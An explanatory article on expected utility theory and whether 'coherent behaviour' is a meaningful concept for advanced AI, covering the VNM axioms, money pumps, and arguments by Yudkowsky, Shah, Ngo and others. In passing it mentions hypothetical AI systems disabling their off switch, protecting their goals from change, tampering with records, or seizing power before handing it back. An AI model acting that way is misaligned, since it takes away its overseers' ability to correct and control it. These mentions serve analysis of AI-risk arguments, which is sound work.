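# Is coherent behaviour in the real world a coherent concept?

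## What does it mean for an agent to be coherent?

Decision theorists call an agent coherent when its preferences satisfy a short list of consistency conditions, the axioms of expected utility theory. Such an agent behaves as if it assigned a number to every possible outcome and always chose the option with the highest average. The agent may be a person, a company, an animal or a piece of software, because the axioms concern only preferences. Economists have used the idea since the 1940s as a model of rational choice. More recently, researchers who study the risks of advanced AI have used it to predict how machines more capable than people will behave. Their predictions require "coherent" to describe what a system does in the world over days or years, and critics doubt that the word has a definite meaning when used that way.

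### Outcomes, lotteries and preferences

The theory starts from a set of outcomes, which are the things the agent's preferences rank. Exactly one of them happens. At a fruit stall, the outcomes might be "gets an apple", "gets a banana" and "gets a cherry". The mathematics allows anything to be an outcome, including a meal, a death, the state of the world at noon tomorrow or the whole history of the universe. Whoever applies the theory has to choose what counts as an outcome, and much of the later dispute is about that choice.

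A lottery assigns a probability to each outcome, with the probabilities summing to 1. A 25% chance of A and a 75% chance of B is written 0.25A + 0.75B, and a certain outcome is simply a lottery that gives it probability 1. The prizes in a lottery can themselves be lotteries, in which case the theory multiplies everything out: an even chance of C or of a coin flip between A and B is the same lottery as 0.25A + 0.25B + 0.5C. (An agent that enjoys the suspense of a second coin flip therefore has no way to express that taste, unless the suspense goes into the description of the outcomes.)

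Preferences are comparisons between pairs of lotteries. L ≽ M means the agent ranks L at least as high as M. L ≻ M means it ranks L strictly higher, and L ~ M means it is indifferent between the two.

### The four axioms and the theorem

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the standard result in 1947. It rests on four conditions, called the VNM axioms after von Neumann and Morgenstern.

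- *Completeness*: for any two lotteries, L ≽ M or M ≽ L, or both. The agent can always compare.
- *Transitivity*: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N. Preferences do not run in circles.
- *Continuity*: if L ≽ M ≽ N, there is some probability p for which M ~ pL + (1 − p)N. Some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the one in the middle. Someone who would refuse a free dollar if it came with any risk of death, however tiny, breaks this axiom.
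- *Independence*: for any lottery N and any p above 0 and up to 1, L ≽ M exactly when pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N. If an apple beats a banana, then a coin flip between an apple and a cherry beats a coin flip between a banana and a cherry.

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey written for mathematicians, gives the theorem that follows from them. If a preference relation satisfies all four axioms, there is a function u that assigns a real number to each outcome, such that

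L ≽ M exactly when Σ L(ω)u(ω) ≥ Σ M(ω)u(ω),

where ω runs over the outcomes and L(ω) is the probability that L gives to ω. Each sum is an average of the utilities, weighted by probability: the expected utility of the lottery. The converse holds too, since any agent that always picks the lottery with the higher expected utility obeys the four axioms.

The procedure the proof uses to construct u could also measure it. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C. We set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0, then offer the agent a choice between B for certain and a gamble between A and C, adjusting the odds until the agent is indifferent. Continuity guarantees that such odds exist. If the agent is indifferent when the gamble gives a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of C, then u(B) = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6.

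That number constrains other choices. A coin flip between B and C has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.3, so the agent has to rank it below a 35% chance of A with C otherwise, and above a 25% chance. This follows from independence, which allows the equivalent gamble to replace B in the coin flip.

The choice of 1 and 0 for the two ends was arbitrary. With u(A) = 100 and u(C) = 20, B would have been at 68, and the agent would have made the same choices. In general, u is unique up to replacing it by au + b with a greater than 0, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit are two scales for the same temperatures. So "twice as much utility" has no meaning, and the theorem gives no way to add or compare the utilities of two different agents.

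The theorem also doesn't require any such number to exist inside the agent. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI theorist whose work started much of this debate, describes a hospital administrator, Robert, who has a fixed budget and cares only about saving as many lives as possible. Setting aside complications with options too large for the remaining budget, Robert's spending will look as though he had a consistent price for a life, even though he may find the idea of such a price repugnant. If he takes every option below $500,000 a life, refuses every option above $600,000 and never meets one in between, then prices of $510,000 and $590,000 describe his choices equally well.

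The axioms also permit more than they may seem to. Suppose a person with $1,000 in savings refuses to stake it all on a 20% chance of $10,000. They have turned down a bet with an average payoff of $2,000, but their choice is coherent as long as u($1,000) is greater than 0.2u($10,000) + 0.8u($0). The axioms restrict only how preferences combine, so a coherent person need not care about money or about themselves.

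### What is supposed to be wrong with incoherence?

The usual argument for satisfying the axioms is that someone whose preferences violate one will be worse off for it, and will sometimes lose money.

Suppose a trader prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry and a cherry to an apple, each strongly enough to pay a cent for the fruit she prefers. She starts with an apple. A stallholder offers her a cherry for the apple and a cent, then a banana for the cherry and a cent, then an apple for the banana and a cent. She accepts each offer and ends up with an apple again and three cents less. If her preferences don't change, the stallholder can repeat the cycle until she runs out of money. A money pump is a series of trades like this one, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with less of something it values. The trader has followed a dominated strategy, because keeping the apple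 would have left her with the same fruit and more money.

No assignment of numbers could have represented her tastes, since u(apple) would have to exceed u(banana), u(banana) exceed u(cherry), and u(cherry) exceed u(apple). The same cycle is why she loses money. But the money pump also assumes that she cares about cents and that the apple she ends with counts as the same outcome as the apple she started with.

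Violations of independence can be costly in a similar way. The economist Maurice Allais made one pattern famous, and Yudkowsky works through a simplified version in *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, on Arbital (a website for explanatory articles). Some people choose between $1 million for certain and a 90% chance of $5 million, and most take the certain million. Others choose between a 10% chance of $1 million and a 9% chance of $5 million, and most take the chance at $5 million. But the second pair of options is the first pair with a 90% chance of nothing mixed into both. If u($0) = 0, the first preference requires u($1 million) to be greater than 0.9u($5 million), and the second requires it to be smaller.

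Yudkowsky imagines using a switch to extract money from someone with both preferences. The switch starts at a 10% chance of $1 million, and the player pays a penny to flip it to a 9% chance of $5 million. Two ten-sided dice decide the result. The first gives the player a one in ten chance of staying in the game. A player who stays in now faces a choice between a certain $1 million and a 90% chance of $5 million, and so pays another penny to flip the switch back. That player has spent two pennies to return the switch to where it started. A player eliminated by the first die wins nothing under either setting and has wasted one penny.

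Sometimes the trades alone are almost enough to show the waste. In another of Yudkowsky's cases, Alice begins with 8 apples and 1 orange. She swaps the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then 1 orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She finishes with 5 apples and 1 orange, three apples fewer than she started with. To call this a mistake, an onlooker has to know that Alice would rather have more apples than fewer, but little else about her.

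Philosophers and AI researchers still disagree about how far such examples generalise and whether every agent that breaks an axiom ends up worse off by its own standards.

### Adding time

The fruit stall involved several choices in a row, which the VNM framework does not describe because it has only one set of lotteries and one ranking. The usual tool for repeated choice is the Markov decision process. It consists of states, which describe the world at one moment; actions available in each state; and a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state based only on the present state and the action taken. Often each step also has a numerical reward, and the agent's task is to maximise the total.

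In the stall example, a state is the fruit the trader holds and the number of cents she has, and she starts at (apple, 10). In every state she can *keep* what she has. While she has money she can also *swap*, which costs a cent and gets her the next fruit round the circle. Suppose one swap in ten fails, leaving her fruit and money unchanged. From (apple, 10), *swap* then leads to (cherry, 9) with probability 0.9 and back to (apple, 10) with probability 0.1. If the reward were 1 for every step spent holding an apple and 0 otherwise, she would do best to keep the apple for ever.

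A trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions from beginning to end. If the stall closes after one full circuit, the trajectory is (apple, 10), *swap*, (cherry, 9), *swap*, (banana, 8), *swap*, (apple, 7). A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent would do in every state, including states that never come up. "Swap whenever there is money" is a policy. The trader has a choice in 30 states (three fruits, with one to ten cents), so there are 2³⁰, or just over a billion, policies that pick a definite action in each. Starting from (apple, 10), however, she can only reach ten of those 30 states. She will never hold an apple with nine cents, for example, so nobody will observe what she does in that state, even though her policy specifies it.

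Policies also link back to the VNM theorem, because choosing a policy amounts to choosing a lottery whose outcomes are trajectories. Once the policy is fixed, each trajectory has a definite probability. For example, a trader who always swaps has a 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9% chance of getting round the circle in three attempts. Levine defines a utility maximiser as an agent whose policy gives the highest expected value of a utility function on trajectories. He uses a more realistic setting, the partially observable Markov decision process, where the agent never sees the state itself and has to act on its history of noisy observations and past actions.

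### Yudkowsky's claim

Yudkowsky predicts in his Arbital article that sufficiently optimised agents will appear coherent to us. This prediction brought coherence into debates about AI. "Optimised" here means improved by any process, such as training, evolution, redesign by programmers or the agent's own changes to itself.

His reason begins with the money pump, an argument that violations of coherence correspond to plainly wasteful behaviour. For example, a traveller who pays $50 for a taxi from Berkeley to San Francisco, $50 more to San Jose and another $50 back to Berkeley ends up where she started, $150 poorer. Optimisation that is strong and general enough should remove this kind of waste wherever a better alternative is easy to compute, even if it doesn't aim at rationality. A training process that penalises lost money will discourage the taxi rides, and so will a programmer who notices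 the expense. After enough optimisation, the agent should have no violations simple enough for a human to predict in advance, because those would also have been easy to eliminate.

Perfect coherence requires too much computation for any real agent, so the claim is only about how agents appear. Yudkowsky gives the example of a system that estimates how likely a mathematical statement A is to be true, and later how likely it is that both A and a helpful lemma B are true. Thinking about B may make A look more plausible, so the second estimate can be higher than the first, even though A and B together can't be more probable than A alone. He expects small lapses like this to persist, but he expects lapses to disappear if humans can foresee them and they do enough damage to be worth fixing.

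He lists several ways the prediction could fail. Some incoherences may do no harm, so nothing would remove them. A particular training process might reliably leave one kind in place. Somebody might build a powerful system by running fixed algorithms on enormous amounts of computing power and prevent it from modifying itself. There might also be a better decision theory that nobody has found. He therefore advises against any plan for safe AI that depends on the prediction being true. The prediction is still a strong default expectation, and selection is a plausible mechanism for it. Levine argues similarly, but more cautiously, that competition may over time favour agents that are well described as maximising something.

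### From preferences to behaviour

The VNM theorem is about preferences, while Yudkowsky's prediction is about the observed behaviour, over time, of agents that have to guess at the odds. Richard Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, pointed out that VNM coherence is a property of preferences held at a single moment. Those preferences are hypothetical. They cover every possible pair of lotteries with known probabilities, while in life only one outcome occurs. The agent is then free to rank the others differently. For example, someone who has just won a million dollars will probably care less about the next prize.

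The trader at the fruit stall would violate the VNM axioms if, at one moment, she ranked the three fruits in a circle. But an onlooker sees three swaps, one after another. From each swap, he can infer that she ranked the fruit she took at least as high as the one she gave up (a revealed preference). To conclude that her ranking was circular, he must also assume that her tastes stayed the same throughout and that she regards the last apple as no different from the first. The axioms include neither assumption.

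The coherence theorems and Yudkowsky's prediction together seem to imply that anything much smarter than people should be modelled as an expected utility maximiser, and many researchers consider such maximisers dangerous. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, had already challenged this argument on different grounds in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). He argued that any behaviour fits that description for some utility function, so the description alone cannot show that a machine has goals. In an essay dated 11 February 2019, Ngo concluded that Shah was broadly right but that the matter was more complicated than Shah had made it look, because the answer depends on whether the agent's preferences are about momentary states or whole trajectories. Ngo later added a note saying that he was no longer confident in the two definitions he had used, though he stood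 by the broad argument.

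## Can any behaviour at all be described as maximising a utility function?

Any behaviour can be described as maximising a utility function if the outcomes are whole trajectories. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, Shah shows how to construct, for any policy, a utility function that the policy maximises. The method works as well for a robot that only twitches as for a chess champion. But it no longer works once the outcomes are fixed and we know how the agent chooses between lotteries over them.

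### A utility function to fit any policy

Take a policy that picks a definite action in every situation. Let h stand for the trajectory so far, and a for an action the agent could take next. Shah's function is

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after h, and 0 otherwise.

The utility of a complete trajectory is the sum of these numbers over its steps.

To see that the policy maximises this sum, suppose that every trajectory lasts T steps. Each step contributes at most 1, so no trajectory is worth more than T. An agent that follows the policy collects 1 at every step, however the world responds, so it gets T for certain and no other policy can have a higher expected utility. A policy that has any chance of acting differently has some chance of ending with T − 1 or less, so its expected utility is below T. Another policy can tie only if it differs solely in situations it never reaches.

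The trader at the fruit stall, who paid three cents to get her own apple back, had the policy of swapping whenever she had money. For her, U gives 1 to each *swap* and 0 to each *keep*, so her three swaps score 3. Keeping at any one step and swapping at the other two would have scored 2. Keeping the apple throughout, which looked like the sensible choice, scores 0. By this measure, swapping every time was the best thing she could have done. This holds even if one swap in ten fails, because U depends on what she tries to do, not on what she ends up holding.

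The assumption that all trajectories are equally long matters. Suppose the stall closes for good as soon as the trader swaps. Her policy is to swap immediately, but if she has ever kept her fruit, to go on keeping it. Following the policy gives her 1 and ends the run. If she keeps the apple instead, she gets 0 for that step but 1 for every later *keep*, because the policy then prescribes keeping. Over three steps she gets 2, so the policy no longer maximises U. Assigning 0 to every step after the first departure from the policy fixes this. A co-author of the paper Shah had cited for his construction pointed this out in a comment, and Shah replied that he had been assuming runs that never end.

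In that paper, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Krueger and colleagues proposed training AI systems with a reward function that a separate model learns from a user's feedback. The plan makes sense only if a suitable reward function exists, so they gave a short proof that one does. Let H be the set of trajectories in which the agent behaves as the user intends and avoids faults such as disabling its own off switch. The agent is rewarded every few steps if and only if its trajectory so far belongs to H. As long as H isn't empty, they argue, the best policies for this reward will always produce behaviour from H. If H instead contains the trajectories that an arbitrary policy would produce, the result is Shah's function with the remedy built in.

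Leike and colleagues welcomed this result because it meant that the behaviour they wanted would maximise some reward function. They also warned that even if a reward function exists, models may lack the capacity to represent it or be unable to learn it from a reasonable amount of data. Shah pointed out that every other behaviour maximises some function too. The idea was not new in 2018. The philosopher James Dreier had made much the same argument in the 1990s, and one of Shah's readers had been calling the result the "Texas Sharpshooter Utility Function", after the man who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the holes.

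### Robots that twitch

Shah applied his recipe to three agents that few people would call goal-directed. One is a robot that constantly twitches. Another always chooses the action whose name starts with "A". The third follows a fixed, randomly generated policy that assigns an action to every possible trajectory.

For the second agent, U assigns 1 to any action whose name begins with "A" and 0 to the rest. If a stallholder offers it the options "accept" and "refuse", it will accept every trade until its money runs out. Nothing suggests that this agent values money, even though these trades look like a money pump. Shah says there is no particular way to exploit any of the three agents, and that exploitation hardly makes sense for the robot and the random policy because it is hard to see them as having preferences at all.

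The twitching robot caused more argument. A reader objected that it could be dangerous if it were trying to twitch as much as possible, since it might gather resources to protect itself from breaking down. Shah agreed that a superintelligent machine with that aim would be a threat. But his robot is only a random number generator wired to some motors, and it isn't trying to do anything. If it breaks down, the recipe simply produces a function that assigned utility 1 to its breaking at that exact moment. (If the movements are truly random, U can give 1 to every movement the generator might produce, although a robot that always made the same one of those movements would then score just as well.)

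Even a simple formula about twitching may give an agent no reason to plan ahead. Another commenter suggested a function that assigns 1 to a twitch at the first step, 1/3 at the second, 1/9 at the third and so on. All the later twitches together are worth 1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 + … = 1/2, less than the one available now. An agent that can always twitch therefore never gains by giving up a twitch to secure future ones. A machine that calculates this sum will behave the same way as one that twitches at every step without calculating anything.

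Shah argues that these agents could be intelligent, so they are relevant to the worry about superintelligent machines. An agent might have an excellent model of how the world will develop and how to change it, yet choose its actions without using that model. Shah admits that nobody would build such an agent, but he is attacking only the claim that intelligence by itself implies goals. Any claim about what people would build has to be added to the argument as a separate premise.

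Ronny Fernandez's *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019) summarises the argument that maximising a utility function can't imply being goal-directed, because all behaviour maximises some utility function but not all behaviour is goal-directed. Fernandez considers this technically sound but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and goals.

Katja Grace (2021), restating the argument, adds a step to show that the dispute is about more than the word "goal-directed". Some possible behaviours don't endanger humanity. So if a notion of goal-directedness is compatible with every possible behaviour, we can't infer that a machine is dangerous just from knowing that it is goal-directed in that sense.

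Shah thinks that several familiar arguments about AI risk depend on goals in this way. Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives*, the classic source for the idea that AI systems would protect their goals from change, assumes that the systems have goals and derives from this that they will maximise utility. The coherence theorems do not show the reverse, that a system which maximises utility must have goals. Another common argument is that maximising even a slightly wrong utility function would be catastrophic. Shah's counterexample is a function that gives 1 to some trajectories and 0 to the others, and by mistake gives 1 to a trajectory in which he needlessly stubs his toe. The only harm from this error would be a sore toe. The worry makes sense for errors about high-level concepts, such as whether people care if their experiences reflect reality, but few utility functions are built from such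 concepts. He makes an exception for a machine that contains an explicit utility function and maximises its expectation. Such a function would have to be fairly simple, and simple functions seem to him particularly likely to produce goal-directed behaviour.

### What would show that an agent is not a utility maximiser?

Even if every policy maximises some utility function, the VNM theorem can still have content, depending on what we know about the agent.

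If we have only watched an agent for a while, we have seen one trajectory, and we can always suppose that the agent ranked it above all the alternatives. Grace's restatement addresses this situation, starting from the premise that any observable sequence of behaviour is consistent with maximising expected utility.

The full policy contains much more information, but knowing it does not help either, because Shah's recipe takes the full policy as its input. He attributes the failure to the absence of probabilities. In his set-up, the policy produces a single trajectory. Without chance, the axioms require little more than transitive preferences over outcomes, and ranking the chosen trajectory above the others never makes those preferences circular.

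Choices between lotteries are different. Suppose that an agent prefers A to B, but prefers an even chance of B or C to an even chance of A or C. If a utility function represents these preferences, the first requires

u(A) > u(B),

and the second requires

0.5u(B) + 0.5u(C) > 0.5u(A) + 0.5u(C).

Subtracting 0.5u(C) from both sides and doubling gives u(B) > u(A), which contradicts the first line. No utility function over A, B and C fits this agent, because its preferences violate independence.

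The contradiction depends on A being the same outcome in both choices. If outcomes are whole trajectories, an apple that the trader picks and an apple that she wins on a coin flip belong to different trajectories, and a utility function can value them differently. Her policy alone therefore can't show that she is incoherent. We would also need to know how she ranks lotteries over complete trajectories, and she never faces those choices in a single life at a fruit stall.

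Shah has conceded part of this. A critic later objected that it was misleading to say that all behaviour can be rationalised as maximising expected utility, because we can often specify what a system would do in circumstances that never arise. Shah agreed that expected utility maximisation is not vacuous when we have this counterfactual behaviour, but he did not spell out what it has to include. It must include more than the policy, or his construction would have failed. The most natural reading is that we also need to know how the agent would choose if the same outcomes had different probabilities.

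The critic's example was the bacterium *E. coli*, which swims in search of food and has to use limited resources efficiently. He expected coherence theorems to yield substantial predictions about it that observation might prove wrong. Shah agreed that the necessary assumptions, such as what counts as a limited resource, are often easy and obvious for a particular system like this one. But he was objecting to the abstract argument about a future machine, where we know only that the machine is intelligent and cannot examine its counterfactual behaviour.

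### The theorem as data compression

Shah also interprets the theorem as showing how to describe a set of choices compactly. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. To record which of each pair an agent would choose, we need 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 entries. If the choices are transitive, a ranking of the ten outcomes contains the same information. There are infinitely many lotteries over these outcomes, so we could never list all the choices between them. But if the agent satisfies the four axioms, we can work out any of those choices from its utilities for the ten outcomes.

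The saving is possible because the axioms exclude so much. Leaving out ties, there are 2⁴⁵ ways to fill in the 45 entries, or about 35 trillion, and only 10!, or 3,628,800, of them correspond to a ranking. Transitivity alone rules out all but about one pattern in ten million. If we fixed the ten outcomes in advance and then saw all 45 of an agent's choices, the agent would have had ample opportunity to violate transitivity.

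Shah's function U takes more numbers to write down than the trader's policy has actions. Over three steps with two actions available at each, and with no failed swaps, the trader could face seven situations: one at the start, two after her first action and four after her second. Her policy is a list of seven actions, one for each situation. U has to assign a number to each action in each situation, fourteen in all. The only way to find those numbers is to look up the policy, so U repeats what we already knew and doesn't help to predict anything else.

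The axioms place no limits on the ten utilities themselves. Economists often reach stronger conclusions by adding conditions that aren't part of the theorem, such as that more money is always better. Shah thinks this is why the theorem contributes so little to the case for AI risk, which is about how machines will rank outcomes. He asks readers to imagine a universe without chance in which an AI can predict everything perfectly. Anyone who accepts the case for AI risk should expect it to hold there too. But the AI would have no use for probabilities, and the theorem would imply only that its preferences are transitive. He finds it very hard to believe that a catastrophe could follow from transitivity.

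### Agents that already have goals

A year after Shah's essay appeared, the forum LessWrong invited reviews of the best posts of 2018. Daniel Filan, who worked at the same research centre as Shah, judged that the essay's main argument was true and that its first section proved it. He was less sure about the title, because he counted among "coherence arguments" the idea that an agent won't give away unlimited money for nothing, which does imply some goal-direction. Shah replied that this idea isn't a theorem, since he might give someone unlimited money because he valued their happiness or trusted them to spend it better than he would. Filan explained that he had meant theorems that take the refusal as an axiom and derive something interesting from it. So neither of them was claiming that consistency alone implies goals.

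Filan valued the essay because it "constrains the types of valid arguments" for worrying about goal-directed machines, and Shah thought this description exactly right. Filan also listed questions that the essay leaves open, including how likely a random utility maximiser is to be goal-directed. He guessed that the probability is low. Shah answered that it depends on how we pick the utility function. If we draw a value at random for every possible trajectory of low-level actions, such as muscle movements, he would call the chance astronomically low. But both thought that many powerful systems might be well described as maximising utility in resources, which is a much narrower claim than Shah's recipe supports.

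Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, agreed that the theorems do not imply goal-directed behaviour, but doubted that Yudkowsky had ever said they did. She read him as claiming only that if an agent is goal-directed, it must maximise expected utility, so expected utility is the right mathematical model for such agents. Shah did not think Yudkowsky's intent mattered much, because readers were concluding that the theorems do imply goal-directed behaviour. Like Kosoy, he wrote that the theorem describes how a goal-directed agent should think. Yudkowsky himself commented in 2026 that Shah had missed the argument, since training would remove the odd preferences that Shah's objection relies on.

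Kosoy added that even the conditional claim is of little use by itself, because learning that an agent with goals maximises some utility function does not narrow down its behaviour unless we restrict which functions are allowed. She took this as a sign that the VNM theorem and similar theorems start from the wrong setting and assumptions for studying goals, and she thought finding better ones was a promising line of research.

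## Are preferences about momentary states or about whole trajectories?

Ngo concluded that neither choice gives a useful test of whether an agent's behaviour is coherent. If preferences are about momentary states, the test rules out goals that sensible people have, but has loopholes that allow almost everything else. If they are about whole trajectories, every agent passes.

*Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* exists in two versions. After posting the essay, Ngo noticed problems with his framing and edited it heavily for the Alignment Forum, a site for research on AI safety. He kept the conclusion, dropped an objection about agents whose tastes change, and added objections about indifference and strange beliefs. He also wrote that real choices, unlike those in the VNM theorem, don't come with known probabilities.

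### Two definitions

Ngo treats the real world as a Markov decision process without rewards, in which each state is a snapshot of the whole universe.

Under the state definition, outcomes are states, so a new outcome occurs at every step, and the agent ranks states without regard to what came before. The first version of the essay has a precise test for this. An agent's behaviour is coherent if we can find a fixed value u(s) for each state s such that the agent has always chosen the best action according to the Bellman equations:

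V(s) = u(s) + max Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

Here u(s) is the value of spending one step in s, and V(s) is the value of being in s, including everything that may follow. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. The sum runs over the possible next states, and "max" means that the agent picks the action with the largest sum. Suppose a state worth 1 leads either to a final state worth 5 or to a coin flip between final states worth 12 and 0. The flip has an expected value of 6, so V is 1 + 6 = 7, and a coherent agent takes the flip. An onlooker who doesn't know these values can't call the agent incoherent just for taking the safe option, because the 12 might really be an 8, which would make the flip worth only 4. He has to show that no values would fit the agent's choices.

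Under the trajectory definition, an outcome is an entire trajectory, and only one ever occurs. What the agent wants next can depend on the past in any way.

### The round trip by taxi

The two definitions disagree about the taxi passenger in Yudkowsky's Arbital article. In Ngo's retelling, she pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. Assume that she could have stayed put each time. Let V(F), V(J) and V(B) be the values in dollars of being in San Francisco, San Jose and Berkeley. If she judges each ride by where it takes her, her choices require

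V(J) − V(F) ≥ 50,

V(B) − V(J) ≥ 50,

V(F) − V(B) ≥ 50.

The left-hand sides add up to zero, since each city appears once with a plus and once with a minus. The right-hand sides add up to 150. So no values for the three cities can explain the trip, and the passenger is incoherent. This is true even if she only went to San Jose on her way to Berkeley, because V already includes what she can do next.

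Under the trajectory definition, she may simply like travelling in a circle. If a day touring the three cities is worth $200 to her, the trip leaves her $50 better off than staying at home. Steven Byrnes rereads another of Yudkowsky's examples this way in *Consequentialism and corrigibility*. A restaurant customer keeps paying a cent to swap one pizza for another. This looks like a money pump, but he is buying cheap entertainment if he doesn't care about pizza and enjoys making the waiter run back and forth.

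A reward for each step can be enough to justify the passenger's trips, without a separate value for each whole trajectory. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, added a series of axioms to the VNM axioms and worked out what kind of utility function each one leads to. If the agent cares only about where a trajectory starts and ends, its utility is φ(end) − φ(start), where φ assigns a number to each state. Every round trip then has zero utility, so paying for one is a waste. A weaker axiom allows a separate reward for each step. If the passenger enjoys taxi rides and values each at $60, she gains $10 on every leg after the fare.

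Even the state definition can accommodate her if we describe her states more fully. Suppose she starts in San Francisco with $150, then reaches San Jose with $100, Berkeley with $50 and San Francisco again with nothing. These are four different states, so she can rank each above the one before without contradiction. It would be odd to prefer San Francisco with nothing to San Francisco with $150, and we could rule that out by assuming that she always wants more money, other things being equal. But other things aren't equal if her states also include her memories, because at the end she remembers a tour of the Bay Area.

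Her tastes might also have changed on the way. In the first version, Ngo objected that no coherence theorem requires an agent to keep the same utility function over time. Someone's preferences may change by choice, through blackmail or because of brain damage. He didn't put much weight on this, because a very capable agent has strong reasons to protect its utility function. If it can shape the world as it likes, any change to what it wants can only make things worse by its present standards.

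A commenter thought the objection was wrong. An agent that foresees a change in its tastes can bargain with its future self and pursue a mixture of both sets of goals, which seems strictly better than letting each self undo the other's work. Suppose the passenger wants to be in San Jose today and knows that she will want to be back in San Francisco tomorrow. Both selves might prefer to stay at home and keep the $100. Ngo replied that he hadn't considered this. But the bargain only works if the agent can predict the change and today's self has some way to bind tomorrow's.

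Yudkowsky uses the taxi rides as an example of incoherence, so Ngo infers that he doesn't mean preferences over trajectories, which leaves preferences over momentary states.

### Goals that no single moment can settle

Ngo's main objection to the state definition is that it excludes reasonable goals. Suppose an author wants her book to have at least one reader in each of the next thousand years. The state of the world at any one time doesn't contain enough information to tell whether she has succeeded, because records of earlier readers may be missing or forged. Shah suggested to Ngo the example of a musician who wants to play the whole of a great song. He wouldn't be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing that he had played the rest.

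We can check the author's case with two years instead of a thousand. Let r be the value of a year when somebody reads the book, and n the value of a year when nobody does. She cares only about an unbroken record, so one year with a reader and one without are worth no more to her than two years without. Adding the yearly values gives r + n = n + n, so r = n. But then r + r = n + n, so an unbroken record is also worth no more than two years without a reader.

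The two kinds of preference also lead to different behaviour. If nobody reads the book in year 300, an agent that cares only about an unbroken record has no reason to find a reader in year 301, while an agent that values each year's state separately has as much reason as before.

Ngo thinks that such goals are common. People who believe in keeping promises or acting honestly care about how things come about as well as how they end up, and almost everyone reasons like this some of the time. He also mentions Eric Drexler's proposal to build advanced AI as a collection of services, each with limits on the time and resources it may use. Whether a service has stayed within its limits depends on more than any single state. Byrnes gives the example of an AI with the goal "Humans will eventually be in control". This goal describes a future state, so the AI could achieve it by taking power and handing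 it back later, a plan that the goal "Humans will remain in control" would exclude.

The VNM axioms don't favour states over trajectories. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh describe an agent that goes left or right at one fork, passes through a common midpoint and comes to another fork. The VNM axioms allow the agent to prefer whichever direction it took the first time, so at the midpoint it needs to remember its past to know what it wants. To exclude such agents, they add an axiom of memorylessness, which requires an agent's ranking of possible futures from a state to be the same whatever led up to it. They find this reasonable when the present state contains everything relevant to predicting the future. The author would disagree, because a lapse in year 300 makes the book's later readers worthless to her, even though it may make no difference to who they are.

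Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what we have to add to the VNM axioms if each step's reward is to depend only on the latest observation and action. Suppose that u gives the utility of a trajectory so far, h. We can always define the reward for the next step t as the change in utility that it brings, u(h followed by t) − u(h). But this reward generally depends on the whole of h. To remove the dependence, they need a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. In its simplest form, it applies to an agent that faces two possible trajectories with equal probability and has to go through some extra step before one of them. The agent must not care which one the step delays, even if it much prefers one to the other. The four VNM axioms and this one hold together exactly when there are a reward r(t) and a multiplier γ(t) between 0 and 1 for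 each step, such that

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

The multiplier determines how much everything after the step counts. In *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026), the condition for a reward of this kind to represent preferences over policies is that the preferences satisfy the same five axioms.

This formula can represent the author's goal if a year with a reader gets a reward of 0 and a multiplier of 1, and a year without one gets a reward of −1 and a multiplier of 0. Every unbroken record then scores 0, and every broken one scores −1 because nothing after the first lapse counts. So the plain sum of state values in Ngo's definition can't represent her goal, but some other step-by-step measures can. The agent at the forks is harder to represent, because reversing its preferences between left and right would require a negative multiplier, which the theorem doesn't allow. *On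 The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites a more general result. For each of several formal notions of a task, earlier researchers found a task that no reward based only on the current state and action can capture.

### Adding memory to the state

Engineers handle such tasks by giving the agent memory. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) gives the example of a miner who has to find equipment, then dig up platinum or gold, and then reach a market. The reward comes only at the market and depends on the earlier steps. A reward machine keeps track of which steps are complete. According to *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (2025), researchers have proved that the state of the world and the state of the machine together contain all the information the task requires. For the author, the machine would need to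 record only the year and whether the chain of readers is unbroken.

A comment on Byrnes's essay makes a similar point about the world itself. States contain records, so a preference about the past can be expressed as a preference about what future records contain. The commenter imagines a logbook that records every event as it happens, and he doubts that anyone could secretly alter all the world's records consistently. Byrnes replied by considering two extremes. If the agent can tamper with the logbook, it will, and it no longer has the goal we meant to describe. If nobody can ever tamper with it, we may as well say that the agent has preferences about history and treat the logbook as a detail of how we built it. The author, too, wants people to read her book, and a forged record of readers would not satisfy her.

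Ngo anticipated an even more general version of this reply. The laws of physics appear to be reversible, so a complete description of the universe today may contain enough information to reconstruct its entire history. He set this argument aside because he thought our expectations about advanced AI shouldn't depend on such fine details of physics. He added that if the argument did work, preferences over states would have all the same problems as preferences over trajectories.

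The boundary between a state and a trajectory also depends on how finely we divide time. The commenter who proposed the logbook gives the example of a school day. If each lesson counts as one state, a pupil who loves history and tries to be in that class has a preference about states, while a pupil who wants the breaks evenly spaced has a preference about trajectories. But if the whole day counts as one state, both preferences are about states. The commenter recommends talking about outcomes instead, and admitting that it takes judgement to decide what counts as an outcome.

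### Why every observed sequence fits some trajectory

The trajectory definition can account for the author's and the musician's preferences, but Ngo thinks it fails badly when we can only observe an agent's behaviour. If we could ask the agent about every pair of lotteries over trajectories, we might still find it violating an axiom, but watching it for a limited number of steps can't reveal a violation.

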